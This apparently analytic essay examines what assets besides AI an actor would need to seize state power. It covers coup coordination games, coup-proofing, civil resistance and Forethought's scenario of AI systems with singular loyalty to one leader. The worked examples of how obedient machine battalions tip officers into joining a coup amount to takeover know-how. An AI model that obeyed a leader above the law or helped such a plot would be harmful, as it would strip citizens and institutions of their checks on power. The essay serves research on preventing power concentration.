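# What an actor needs besides AI to gain political and military control

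## What complementary assets are, and what AI capability is being assumed

Researchers who study the political effects of artificial intelligence worry that a very capable system could let one person, company or faction take over a state. Whether it could depends partly on what else the sole owner of the world's best model would need to rule a country. A model is software that runs on chips in data centres. It can draft a decree, plan a campaign or design a drone, but it can't by itself arrest people who ignore the decree, and a tax office has no reason to send its revenue to the model's owner. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, ranks AI-enabled concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, but acknowledges that "just having really good AI doesn't automatically put you in charge of key institutions."

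Business economists use the term "complementary asset" for something besides a technology that an actor must own, command or hire to benefit from it. Here the technology is AI, and the benefit is a would-be ruler's political and military control rather than an inventor's profit.

### Why inventors often lose the profit

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper, Teece asked why firms that invent something important so often lose the profits to other firms. Part of his answer is how easily rivals can copy the invention. Protection is tight when patents, secrecy or the nature of the technology prevent imitation, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and loose when almost anyone can reproduce the idea. The rest of his answer is that know-how earns nothing until somebody manufactures, sells and services a product. When copying is easy and the necessary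 factories or sales networks are scarce, profit tends to go to the firms that hold them, which in an extreme case could take all of it.

Teece's leading case is the CT scanner. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at EMI, a British record and electronics company, did research on pattern recognition in the late 1960s that let him display a scan of a pig's brain. Teece judged the resulting machine the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI brought it to the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals normally ran, so buyers needed training, support and servicing. EMI had no organisation to provide these, could not easily contract for one, and was slow to see that it mattered. General Electric and Technicare already had such organisations and a reputation among hospitals, and they could take the scanner apart and copy its essential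 features. GE began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had passed EMI, and GE soon passed Technicare. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in October 1979. That same year, the collapse of the scanner business led to EMI's rescue by Thorn Electrical Industries, which later sold what was left of the business to GE.

The missing service network only partly explains EMI's failure. In 1977 the Carter administration began to require federal approval for expensive hospital equipment, which cut the market sharply just as competition arrived. Teece also thinks EMI could probably have found a partner such as Siemens. The lack of a service network could have been fixed, but EMI didn't fix it in the few years before imitators caught up.

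Teece sorts complementary assets by how the innovation and the asset depend on each other. A generic asset serves many purposes and needs no tailoring. A running-shoe factory, for example, uses mostly general equipment, apart from the moulds for the soles. With a specialised asset, only one side depends on the other. Container shipping needed lorries, but lorry owners could convert from containers to flatbeds at low cost. With a cospecialised asset, each side depends on the other, as Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops that could service it did. Firms can hire generic assets by ordinary contract. The other kinds are harder to get, because somebody must invest in equipment or skills that lose their value if the partnership fails.

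Teece argues that an inventor with ironclad protection has time to build or buy the missing assets while rivals are kept out. The sole owner of a model that nobody can copy is therefore in a better position than EMI was. The serious threat to a well-protected inventor is that someone else has exclusive control of a specialised asset, which Teece says rarely happens without the government's cooperation. Governments routinely keep exclusive control of armies, police forces and tax offices.

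Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, later classed AI as an "enabling technology", one that keeps improving and makes further inventions possible. Pioneers of such technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create, because most of it spills over to others. He also added to the theory that the bottleneck, the scarce asset that attracts the profit, can change over time. The paper predates the commercial AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in 2022, and even a tiny fraction of an enormous value is a large sum. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that owning the best technology automatically makes an actor the richest, let alone puts it in power.

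### Where the comparison with politics holds and where it fails

The pattern of dependence also applies well to political and military control. Office space and accountants are generic assets for a would-be ruler, as they are for anyone else. An army is a specialised asset, because the AI owner depends on it but it can function without the AI owner. A fleet of military drones built around one company's model would be cospecialised, since neither the fleet's commander nor the company could easily replace the other.

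In markets, partners can rely on contracts and courts. When Apple wanted Canon's help in developing its LaserWriter printer, it persuaded Canon to take part by contracting to pay for a certain number of copier engines. An AI owner who needs a general's help to seize power can promise him money or a ministry afterwards, but the general knows that no court will enforce the promise. The general can also keep power for himself, much as Teece warns that a commercial partner may "run with the technology" and become a competitor. An elected leader who stretches his powers, or a company that sells software to a defence ministry, can still use contracts and courts until they openly break the law, and perhaps afterwards if the judges cooperate.

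Teece advises firms to buy assets that are too important to rent. A firm can buy a service network, but nobody can buy an army's obedience in the same way, because soldiers can change their minds. Machines that enforce orders would change this because they can be owned, but ownership is a legal claim that the state upholds. A company that turned against its government could no longer rely on patents, leases or police protection for its data centres, and would have to protect its model through secrecy and physical security alone.

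The stakes also affect how other people behave. EMI kept collecting royalties after it lost, but a failed contender for power may lose his liberty or his life, and so may his allies. The holders of useful assets therefore have strong reasons to wait and see who is winning.

### Power and its sources

Discussions of power usually start with the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. He found this too broad for sociology, since almost any quality or circumstance might let a person prevail in some situation, so he added a narrower concept, the probability that a given group of people will obey a specific command. For example, a big bank that forces smaller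 banks into a cartel has influence over them, but it has command only if it issues orders, the smaller banks obey them as orders, whatever their content, and somebody supervises the result.

Controlling a country means being able to have one's orders carried out across its territory despite resistance. An AI company that every business relied on would, like a big bank, have a great deal of power because it could set prices and withhold service, but it might still be unable to conscript anyone.

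In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann names four sources of power that such control rests on. Ideological power comes from people's need for meaning and for shared norms and rituals, and churches and nationalist movements have it. Economic power comes from producing and distributing what people consume. Military power is organised violence, and political power is the regulation of a territory by a state. Mann separates the last two, although most theorists treat military power as one aspect of state power. *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, Domhoff's summary of Mann's theory, gives two reasons for the separation. Most states in history did not control all the armed forces on their land, and even an army under official state control usually remains a separate organisation, which is how generals come to overthrow governments.

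Domhoff thinks the holder of one source of power can turn it into the others. Economic power can become political power and religious power can generate military power, much as energy changes form. Mann is more guarded. He writes that the sources have "a relative degree of autonomy", and that no single one can determine the overall structure of a society without the others mixed in. The reasonable reading is that conversion happens but is only partial. A billionaire can pay for a newspaper or a militia, but must then run an unfamiliar kind of organisation, and may be bad at it. Neither writer specifies how much of one kind of power it takes to gain a given amount of another.

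Mann also rejects the sociologist Ralph Schroeder's proposal to count science as an autonomous source of power. Science has enormously increased what people can do together but has given scientists little power over anyone else. It made nuclear power possible, and political, military and economic leaders took charge of it. This history is a good reason to expect AI developers to end up serving whoever holds the other assets. The reason is weaker if AI systems, unlike discoveries in physics, can do the work of officials and soldiers.

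### Taking control and holding it

Governing a country takes more than seizing its capital. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of power that help explain why. Despotic power is rulers' ability to act without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout the country. Mann's Red Queen can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed, but only if the victim is at hand. Roman and Chinese emperors had almost unlimited despotic power but little control over anyone out of sight. Leaders of modern democracies, by contrast, cannot simply kill or expropriate opponents, but the state taxes income at source and can enforce its will almost anywhere within the day.

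Someone who took over a modern state would hope to inherit its infrastructural reach and add despotic power. Mann suspects that adding despotic power weakens that reach. He thinks this probably happened to some extent in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which came close to combining the two, and that neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did as a result. The scale of the Soviet war effort makes that comparison debatable, but the underlying worry is sound because a modern state's reach consists largely of people and firms who file returns, answer letters and turn up for work.

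*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, draws a similar distinction for AI. Under its definition, AI must first enable a small group to acquire power, the group must then use it to disempower a majority of people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. An asset that helps with the first step may be useless for the last. An actor who paralysed a country's army for a week might take the capital but would still have no means of collecting next year's taxes. Entrenchment depends on slower changes. For example, a leader may stop needing the generals and senior officials who might remove him, or citizens may lose the leverage that their labour and military service gave them.

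### Five assets and what AI can do to them

For political and military control, the assets that matter most are these:

- an enforcement apparatus, meaning the soldiers, police, officials and informers, or machines in their place, who carry out orders and punish refusal;
- robots, and the factories that make them;
- money;
- legitimacy, a widespread belief that an actor is entitled to rule, so that people comply without being forced;
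- access to critical systems, the military, government, communications, payment, power and computing systems on which a state's working depends.

They overlap with Mann's sources of power but don't match them one for one. For instance, officials and soldiers both enforce orders, but officials fall under political power and soldiers under military power.

AI can affect any of these assets by replacing it, by helping whoever controls the AI acquire it, or by raising its value to whoever already has it. Replacement means the actor needs less of the asset. 80,000 Hours cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, to show how many people large undertakings have needed. An AI workforce might do much of the intellectual labour of such a project without anyone having to win those people over. Acquisition means using AI to earn money, recruit allies or gain a position inside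 an institution. The cotton gin illustrates the third effect, because landowners stood to gain from rising land prices without inventing anything. Eli Whitney patented the gin in 1794 but lost his profits in litigation over infringement. Teece recounts the economist Jack Hirshleifer's point that Whitney could have foreseen the rise in land prices and speculated on it.

These effects favour different people. If AI replaces soldiers, an outsider without an army gains most. If AI makes an existing security service better at finding dissidents, the government that already has the service gains. Stead and Hobbs list this combination of AI and an existing security service among the ways AI could produce a lopsided advantage. Using AI to help acquire assets falls somewhere between these two cases, and its effect depends heavily on whether the other side has similar AI and how much time it has to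 respond.

### Three levels of capability

What an actor needs besides AI depends on how capable the AI is. Current systems are those in use in 2026. Expert-level AI matches top human specialists at most cognitive work. Superhuman AI far exceeds them in fields such as strategy, persuasion, cyber operations and weapons design. Asking what else an actor needs assumes, at every level, that the AI obeys that actor.

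To judge what expert-level AI would make possible, one can ask what an actor could achieve with a vast staff of excellent lawyers, engineers, planners and propagandists who never tired or resigned. Governments and large companies have had big expert staffs, though never on that scale, so history is some guide. It is much less of a guide to superhuman AI. 80,000 Hours describes a possible future in which leading projects run millions of superintelligent systems that think many times faster than people. It suggests that whoever controls them might talk others into ceding power or rapidly build a secret military force. The article calls this "even more sci-fi" than an automated coup. If the article is right, the controller may need few other assets at the start.

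In late 2026 the leading systems are between the first two levels. They equal or beat specialists on many well-defined problems, especially in mathematics and programming, and can work on long tasks with limited help. But their abilities are uneven, people still choose their goals and correct much of their longer work, and no system has been shown to match top specialists across most cognitive work. There is also no sole owner, because several companies have systems of comparable strength. These companies depend on a few suppliers, and even the owner of the best model could be renting the computers it runs on. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's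 AI computing capacity.

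## Why rulers have needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers fire guns, clerks send out tax demands, and railway workers run troop trains. Most of the time these people obey out of habit, so their power to refuse is easy to overlook. It shows most clearly during a coup, when soldiers get orders from two rival leaderships and have to choose which to obey.

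### Coups as a guess about other officers

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups. He counts an event as a coup attempt only if it involves part of the state's own military, police or security forces, and as a success if it displaces the government for at least a week (quoted in Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*). About half of the attempts, 238, succeeded. The definition excludes mercenary attacks, revolutions and civil wars. Every plotter in the data therefore had some of the state's armed men from the start, so the success rate is weak evidence of how an outsider with none would fare.

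Singh calls a coup a coordination game, which he defines as a situation where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects earlier writers' views that a coup is a small battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, or a violent election, won by the side whose cause officers prefer. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach's 2017 review of Singh's book, explains why. Both sides want to rule the country rather than wreck it, so they hold back force and tend to surrender or flee when they start to lose. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They thought about their own interests and the safety of their soldiers, and backed whoever looked likely to win.

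A small example shows how this works. Suppose an officer commands a battalion near the capital. Staying out of the coup is worth 0 to him. Joining a coup that wins is worth 1, perhaps because he gets a promotion, and joining one that fails costs him 3, because he may go to prison or be shot. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, the average value of joining is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3.

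This is above 0 only when *p* is above 3/4, so he joins only if he believes success is more than 75% likely. Whatever he thinks of the government or the plotters, he stays in barracks at 70% and joins at 80%. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

A coup's chance of success depends on which commanders join, so each commander bases his decision on what he expects the others to do. The coup succeeds if they all expect each other to join and fails if they all expect each other to stay out, and in both cases their expectations prove correct because they act on them. The same army with the same weapons can produce either result, so the plotters' main task is to change what officers expect.

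Staying out may not be safe either. If the winners purge officers who failed to help, and being purged has a payoff of −1 for our officer, then staying out is worth −*p* instead of 0, and his threshold drops to 60%. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models this effect, with undecided officers rushing to join because the losers will be purged. The effect has a limit in the model, because a junta that people fear enough is no longer worth joining.

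### What a broadcast or a captured building does

Plotters usually try to seize the radio or television station early. Suppose an officer will join a coup only if he thinks its chance of success is above 75%, and he starts at 60%. Suppose plotters announce victory on national radio in 90% of successful coups and 30% of failed ones. When he hears the announcement, he should raise his estimate to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 82%, which is enough for him to join. These figures are invented, but they show how an announcement can win over an officer who has no other reason to support the plotters.

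The announcement also reaches the other commanders, and each knows the rest have heard it. Those who started at 60% have probably crossed the threshold too, which makes the coup more likely to succeed. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, a 2016 radio interview, Singh says that Twitter, by contrast, spreads information privately, so people can't tell who else has seen it. He explains the capture of buildings in a similar way. A parliament has no tactical value, but everyone can see from a new flag on its roof who seems to be in charge.

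The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is the hardest of Singh's cases to explain with the battle theory. The plotters had the top commanders on their side and much more force than the defenders of Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Yeltsin's camp spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. According to Orbach's account of Singh's book, the plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey and cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment.

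Coups led by senior officers succeed more often. Singh puts the success rate at almost 70% for coups led by generals, with lower rates for those led by majors and colonels and by junior officers and enlisted men. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, sorted 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017 by whether the leaders belonged to the political elite, whatever their formal rank. Elite officers, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, succeeded in 76.4% of attempts, and other officers in 29%. Singh argues that senior officers have the connections and authority to make a coup's outcome look already decided. Generals also command more troops, which could also explain their success, but colonels and majors directly control the fighting units, and Capozza notes that the plotters with the least firepower succeed most often.

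Capozza also warns against reading the overall success rate as a measure of how fragile governments are. Plotters choose when to act, and they wait until their prospects justify the risk of hanging. In the terms of the example above, a success rate near one-half would mean that they value winning about as much as they fear losing. The rate has barely changed even as coups have become rarer. *Coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts since 1950 in the dataset of the political scientists Powell and Thyne, about half of them successful. Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

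Coordination theory doesn't explain every coup's outcome. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz points to a 1967 attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the messages but failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested them. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured the state broadcaster and had a newsreader read an anonymous statement, which Singh thought lacked credibility. President Erdoğan reached the public through CNN Türk, which the plotters had not yet shut down, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. The Nation's *Why Turkey’s Coup Failed* adds that the chief of staff, Hulusi Akar, refused to join even when the plotters took him hostage, and that most of the army opposed them. Orbach concludes that capturing one station can no longer decide a coup in a country with many channels.

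Orbach also disputes Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter. In February 1936 junior Japanese officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and killed several leading politicians and commanders. Some senior generals were inclined to support them until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered the revolt put down. I doubt this refutes the theory, because an officer who privately favoured the rebels could still predict that his colleagues would obey the emperor. But beliefs about who has the right to rule do limit what plotters can make people expect.

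### Paying the people whose support counts

A ruler who survives the first week still has to keep supporters for years. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out a theory of how rulers do this. In the theory, the selectorate is the people with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the coalition is roughly as many voters as it takes to win. In a military regime, the coalition may be a few dozen officers.

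The size of the coalition affects how a leader spends public money. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $1 million. If he needs 10 million, he can give each only $100, and he would probably do better to spend the money on roads or hospitals they can all use. The authors use this to explain why leaders with small coalitions favour private rewards and leaders with large ones favour public goods, without assuming that democratic leaders are kinder people.

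Supporters have more reason to stay loyal when the selectorate, the pool from which a ruler can draw supporters, is large, because those who help a challenger can't be sure of a place in the new coalition. If the challenger needs 1,000 people and can pick any of a million, a randomly chosen member has a one in 1,000 chance of being included. If the pool contains only 2,000, the chance is one in two, so the incumbent must pay more to keep supporters from leaving. Rigged elections with universal suffrage suit a dictator partly because they give him a huge pool of possible replacements.

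The model unrealistically assumes that all supporters matter equally and that challengers pick allies at random. In practice, a tank commander matters more than a provincial clerk, and challengers choose their allies deliberately. The statistical evidence is also disputed. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that many of the book's results disappear once the analysis controls properly for democracy, and its authors defended a revised set of tests. Those results aren't needed to support the narrower claim that a ruler must keep some group of supporters better off than a rival could.

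### Guarding against the guards

The people a ruler arms to protect him are also the people best placed to remove him. Researchers call measures against this danger coup-proofing. *Coup-proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how rulers in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria gave sensitive posts to people with special ties to them, built militaries parallel to the regular army, set up internal security agencies and funded all of these well. Coordination theory suggests that a second army helps because a colonel plotting a coup, who might persuade his fellow officers in the regular army, also has to guess what a separate force will do when it has its own commander and its own favours to lose.

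The evidence that rival security forces protect rulers from coups is fairly good but limited. Powell (2017) cites several studies, including one by Erica De Bruin, which find that rival forces make coups less likely. But in data on security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, De Bruin found that rival forces make coup attempts more likely to fail without clearly deterring them. She also found that creating a new force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year, presumably because the existing army sees a threat to its position. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that coup-proofing measures buy rulers time but leave the underlying risk high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) stress that elite officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different incentives and opportunities, so a measure that stops one group may not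 stop the other.

Quinlivan found that coup-proofing reduces a state's usable military strength. Measures that make it hard for units to conspire also make it hard for them to fight together, and a commander chosen for his family ties may be a poor one. Powell adds that the problem is worst when a leader is reluctant to send his protective forces away from the capital, because this makes things easier for rebels elsewhere. Coup-proofing can still help a ruler stay in power. Saddam Hussein's Iraq was overwhelmingly defeated in the Gulf War of 1991, but enough loyal and organised units survived to crush the poorly armed civilians and broken army units that then rose against him.

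A parallel army may protect a ruler from the regular army, but he needs its loyalty too. Dividing his forces makes it harder for soldiers to act together against him, but any of them can still refuse his orders.

### When officials, workers and crowds refuse

Officials and workers can bring down a new government even when soldiers hold the capital. In March 1920 a brigade of right-wing paramilitaries marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a politician and former civil servant, as chancellor of Germany. The army's leaders declined to fire on the brigade, and the elected government fled. Trade unions then called a general strike that stopped transport and much of the city's power and water supply. Many senior civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after about four days. Orbach criticizes Singh for starting his data in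 1950, which leaves this case out. The case counts against Singh's view that civilians hardly matter.

The best-known evidence on civilian refusal comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns, which relied on methods such as strikes, boycotts and demonstrations, fully succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent campaigns.

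Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the higher success rate of nonviolent campaigns to their size. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, some 150,000 more than the average violent one, because old people, parents and cautious people can join a strike but rarely join a guerrilla band. A large and varied crowd is likely to include soldiers' relatives and neighbours, and it gives soldiers less reason to fear for their lives if they disobey. Chenoweth and Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. In the Philippines in 1986, for instance, the defence minister and a senior general broke with President Ferdinand Marcos, and crowds gathered around their camps to protect them. Troops sent to attack refused, and Marcos left the country within days.

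This seems to conflict with Capozza's claim that a mob is not a small coup and that numbers add nothing by themselves. Both can be true if crowds matter mainly through their effect on people with guns. A crowd forces a soldier to decide whether he will shoot, and a strike shows him that the government is losing control. But the example of the wavering officer also suggests that soldiers may desert a government because they can see it's about to fall, in which case defections are a sign of a campaign's success as well as a cause of it.

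Critics have questioned the comparison between nonviolent and violent campaigns. The data include only campaigns that grew large enough to be noticed, and peaceful movements that the police break up early may be recorded less often than failed insurgencies. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the dataset omits relevant campaigns and that many of those it labels nonviolent included rioting or stone-throwing. In his recount, the advantage of strict nonviolence largely disappears. This matters less here than it does for activists choosing tactics, because a crowd that throws stones is still far weaker than an army and wins mostly when the army doesn't use its full force.

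Later data suggest that popular refusal has become a less reliable check on rulers. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth extended the count to 627 campaigns up to 2019. Nonviolent campaigns still succeeded more often than violent ones over the whole period, but fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 8% of violent ones. Chenoweth suggests that recent movements have been smaller relative to population and have relied too much on street protests, while governments have learned to divide and outlast them.

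How many people a ruler needs also depends on whether he is taking power or holding it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A few hundred or a few thousand active helpers may therefore be enough to seize power, provided the rest of the army stays in its barracks. Governing afterward takes far more people, and Kapp could not get nearly enough of them. More money or better weapons would have let him make larger offers and worse threats, but people could still have refused. A ruler could dismiss any one of these people, but until now he has had to rely on a replacement who could also refuse, which a machine built to obey would not do.

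## Whether AI can replace the people who enforce orders

In their April 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think advanced AI could free a ruler from the need to win people over. The ruler could rely instead on an AI workforce with singular loyalty, meaning that it openly obeys one person or a small group above the law and the institution it works for. A leader has to keep earning soldiers' allegiance, but he could have AI systems designed to be loyal to him.

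### The argument for singular loyalty

The argument is that rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse orders, but that AI will eventually outperform the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and that robots under its control will do soldiers' physical work. Armies and governments will deploy such systems widely, since an army that held back would fall behind its rivals. Some of these systems will put a leader's orders above the law. A leader with enough of them can defy everyone else, break strikes by replacing the strikers, and later discard even the allies who helped him.

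The claim about leaders' orders is the easiest to doubt, because defence ministries have good reason to want machines that respect the law, and Forethought expects strong pressure in that direction. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that the machines obey him. Designers would also struggle to write rules for a constitutional crisis in which two authorities disagree about what the law requires. In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, a country that fears war buys robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. The head of state ends up with a force he could use for a coup, although nobody intended to build one.

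An actor need not automate the whole army, since a few battalions' worth of force may be enough if other units stay out of the way. Forethought's examples are much smaller than a battalion: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and only 10 in Ghana in 1981. The Gabon coup also shows how much depends on others staying out, since French troops put the president back in office within days. These cases are weaker evidence for what a small robot force could do, because other officers can learn something about the army's mood when human soldiers mutiny, but not when robots obey their controller.

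The report states that its argument depends on AI far more capable than any available in 2025, and that singular loyalty matters only once armies and governments have deployed such AI in important roles. AI has improved quickly since 2025, but no army is known to have deployed robots that can do an infantryman's whole job.

### How obedient machines change officers' guesses

Machines can affect a coup even if the army is only partly automated. Take the officer from the earlier example, who joins a coup only when he thinks success is more than 75% likely. Suppose there are ten battalions near the capital, he commands one of them, and a coup succeeds if at least six take part. He knows little about the other nine commanders, so he gives each a 50% chance of joining, independently of the rest. If he joins, the coup needs at least five of those nine. The chance of that is 50%, which is below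 his threshold, so he stays in barracks.

If machines that are certain to obey the plotter replace two of the human battalions, the coup needs only three of the other seven human commanders to join, and the chance of that is 77%. The officer joins, although the machines alone are four battalions short of what the plotter needs.

| Machine battalions (of ten) | Chance of success if the officer joins and each colleague is 50% likely to join | How likely he must think each colleague is to join before he joins |
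|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 61% |
| 1 | 64% | 56% |
| 2 | 77% | 49% |
| 3 | 89% | 39% |
| 4 | 97% | 24% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% |

With four machine battalions or fewer, the coup still fails if every officer expects the others to stay out, because one officer joining alone brings the total to at most five, and the coup needs six. With five, a single officer can make the coup succeed, so expecting the others to stay out no longer keeps officers from joining. With six, the plotter doesn't need any officers.

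The numbers are invented, and real officers' guesses about each other are not independent, since they hear the same rumours. The most important assumption is that the machines are certain to obey. Forethought thinks armies are more likely to deploy systems that nobody has trained on coups, which might or might not obey orders to take part in one. Machines that run the same software would probably all obey or all refuse. If the officer thinks the two machine battalions have a 50% chance of obeying and will otherwise stay out, his estimate of success falls back to 50%, the same as with no machines. He needs to be about 96% sure that they will obey before he joins. A convincing public demonstration of the machines' obedience would therefore help a plotter a lot, but it would be hard to stage without revealing his plans.

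### Watching people

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informers, which together made up about one in sixty of the country's some 16 million people. Much of their work was watching, listening and writing reports, and AI can already do a good part of it.

The best evidence on whether facial recognition keeps people quiet comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. In about 28,000 of these contracts, police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. When local unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much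 it normally varies), local agencies' purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Police buy AI where they have had trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would mislead. The researchers instead used the weather. From 18 measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, they worked out which local conditions tend to go with unrest on days when people elsewhere in China are also protesting. They found that these conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more facial-recognition AI. In a prefecture (an administrative district below the province) with an average stock of police AI, an increase of one standard deviation in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, it raised unrest by about 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought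 cameras along with the software, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and the researchers detected no such effect from AI that other public bodies bought.

The estimate of a quarter is fairly shaky. In two of the four versions of the test, it meets only the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance. Although the weather varies by chance, police forces don't buy AI at random, and those that buy it may differ in other ways from those that don't. Beraja and his co-authors checked some possible differences, such as past unrest and local leaders' hopes of promotion, and found that they did not explain the result. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

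They also found that a year after a police department bought the technology, it was hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of its recruits went to desk jobs rather than patrols. So the software did some of the work of officers on the street, but departments still wanted people to interpret its output.

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei attributes the reach of Chinese surveillance mainly to organisation: party branches, police officers who keep suspects under watch, and informers, who he estimates make up around 1% of the population. Language models could reduce the need for some of these people, because they can read what people write as well as recognise their faces. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably Chinese, whose users wanted help with code and sales material for a tool that searched social media for calls to protest.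 The Stasi left behind about 111 kilometres of files, and expert-level AI could have read all of them. But a ruler would still need people or machines to go to the suspects' homes.

### Administering them

Governments have used computers for much of their arithmetic for decades. Tax offices in Denmark and Estonia, for example, send citizens returns that are already filled in. Early trials of generative AI in government changed much less. The British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months in late 2024, and participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of the tool and found no good evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. In both trials, staff used the software for drafts, summaries and searches, and officials still made the decisions. The systems of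 2026 are much more capable, but a government that wants to hand decisions over to them must also rewrite its procedures, connect old databases and settle who answers for mistakes.

In the mid-2010s, Australia's welfare agency handed decisions to software far simpler than AI. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, compared benefit claims with averaged tax records and automatically sent out demands for repayment. Many officials had previously checked such cases by hand, and any of them might have objected to the policy. The software let a few officials at the top carry it out without them. The method was unlawful, but the agency pursued hundreds of thousands of people before complaints and lawsuits from the public forced the government to abandon the scheme. A royal commission condemned it in 2023.

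Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use those powers fully, for instance by taking selected opponents to court, without asking thousands of investigators and lawyers to take part. This helps someone who already runs a government much more than it helps an outsider, who has no such powers.

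Automation could also have changed the outcome for Wolfgang Kapp, whom Germany's central bank refused to pay in 1920. An automatic payment system would have paid whoever held the proper authorisation. Kapp would still have needed to get that authorisation, and he would still have faced the general strike. To be safe from strikes, a ruler would also have to automate railways and power stations, which takes machines as well as software.

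### Using force

Machines have replaced soldiers more in Ukraine than in any other war. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence research institute, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked a Russian position near Kharkiv with only ground robots and drones. In July 2025 another brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines with no Ukrainian infantry present.

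All these machines needed people to operate them. A small attack drone, which a pilot steers by watching video through goggles, usually has a crew of about three or four, including a navigator and someone who prepares the explosive. Even with these crews, Watling and Reynolds found that 60–80% of the drones failed to reach their targets. Larger aircraft need far more people. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, including the mechanics and the analysts who studied its video.

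Software is reducing these numbers. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit was using a program that let small groups of drones coordinate their own attacks, and that three people could run a mission that would otherwise have taken nine. A plotter who wanted to run a thousand such missions at once would still need 3,000 people who could refuse, as well as others to repair and supply the drones. Ukraine was badly short of infantry in 2025, despite having one of the most heavily automated forces in the world.

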